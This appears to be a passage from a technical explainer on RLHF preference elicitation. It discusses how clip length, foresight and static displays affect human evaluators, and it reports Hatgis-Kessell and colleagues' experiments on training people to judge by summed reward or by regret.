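Experimenters who do not want to use single steps can still shorten the clips. With g = 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip counts 0.6% as much as the last, compared with 66% in a five-step clip and 90% in a two-step clip. Shorter clips also make it easier to learn from peak evaluators. If steps are independent and log-odds are small, an improvement in a middling step counts for 0.2% of its true value in ten-step clips, 6% in five-step clips and 50% in two-step clips.

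However, a short clip may leave out what the evaluator needs to see. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a double backflip. An agent trained with a reward that depended only on the current step failed to learn it, because the reward has to reflect how many times the robot has turned. A clip shorter than the jump could not show an evaluator whether the robot had completed both turns.

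Short clips also make foresight more important, because they contain less reward. In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues designed, a step towards the destination and a step away from it both usually have a reward of −1. An evaluator who prefers the step towards the destination is then judging entirely by what is likely to happen next. As before, this foresight is harmless only if evaluators also subtract the value of the starting state.

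Starting both clips in the same state hides whether they do, because that state's value then cancels out. With one-step clips, the comparisons also don't show how steps in one state compare with steps in another, so experimenters would have to compare steps from different states as well.

Cutting clips at random helps because the same step then appears early in some clips and late in others. Static displays should reduce the evaluator's reliance on memory, but they can show only what the designer thought to include. For example, a plot of a robot's distance from its goal would not show that the robot was lying on its back.

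### Teaching people to follow the model

Instead of adapting the model to the evaluator, experimenters can ask the evaluator to follow the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with the same delivery game. Some groups received help in judging by the sum of rewards and others in judging by segment regret. The researchers tried three kinds of help:

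- **Display:** the interface showed the sum or the regret of each clip next to it.
- **Training:** participants learned to calculate the sum or the regret, then practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12.
- **Wording:** instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the interface asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for the sum) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret).

The table shows how often participants chose the clip with the higher sum or the lower regret, first in the control group and then in the group that received help.

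| Help | Agreement with the sum | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The display had the largest effect within the delivery game, but unlike training and wording, it requires knowing the reward the program is supposed to learn. Training people to sum carried over to a new game with different rewards, while training them to use regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and participants did report more difficulty concentrating. The groups were small, with 10 people each for training and 9 each for wording.

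Better agreement did not always lead to a better reward. In the same game, the summed-reward model learned worse policies from the choices of participants trained to sum than from those of the control group. The researchers attributed this to generating the clips from random actions, which produced too few pairs in which one clip ended early. These pairs determine the constant added to every step's reward. Adding 50 such pairs, with choices made by a computer, improved the results for all groups. In the other experiments, near-optimal policies were more common when participants had help with summing.

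Participants trained to sum were not fully convinced that the sum was the right criterion. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they rated it 4.2 on average, while those trained to use regret rated regret 6.3. Some may therefore have given answers they did not consider right. The instructions for summing ruled out choosing a path because the van looked likely to score more later, as many people do without training.

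It is unclear whether training would also correct a peak or recency bias. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the sum only with measures that look ahead, and their clips of about three steps were easy to remember. Participants also knew what each object was worth, whereas evaluators of a new task would have to assign a value to every step and keep a running total, possibly over 50 steps. Experimenters could check whether the training works by running the order and replacement tests before and after it, using clips as long as those in the real task.
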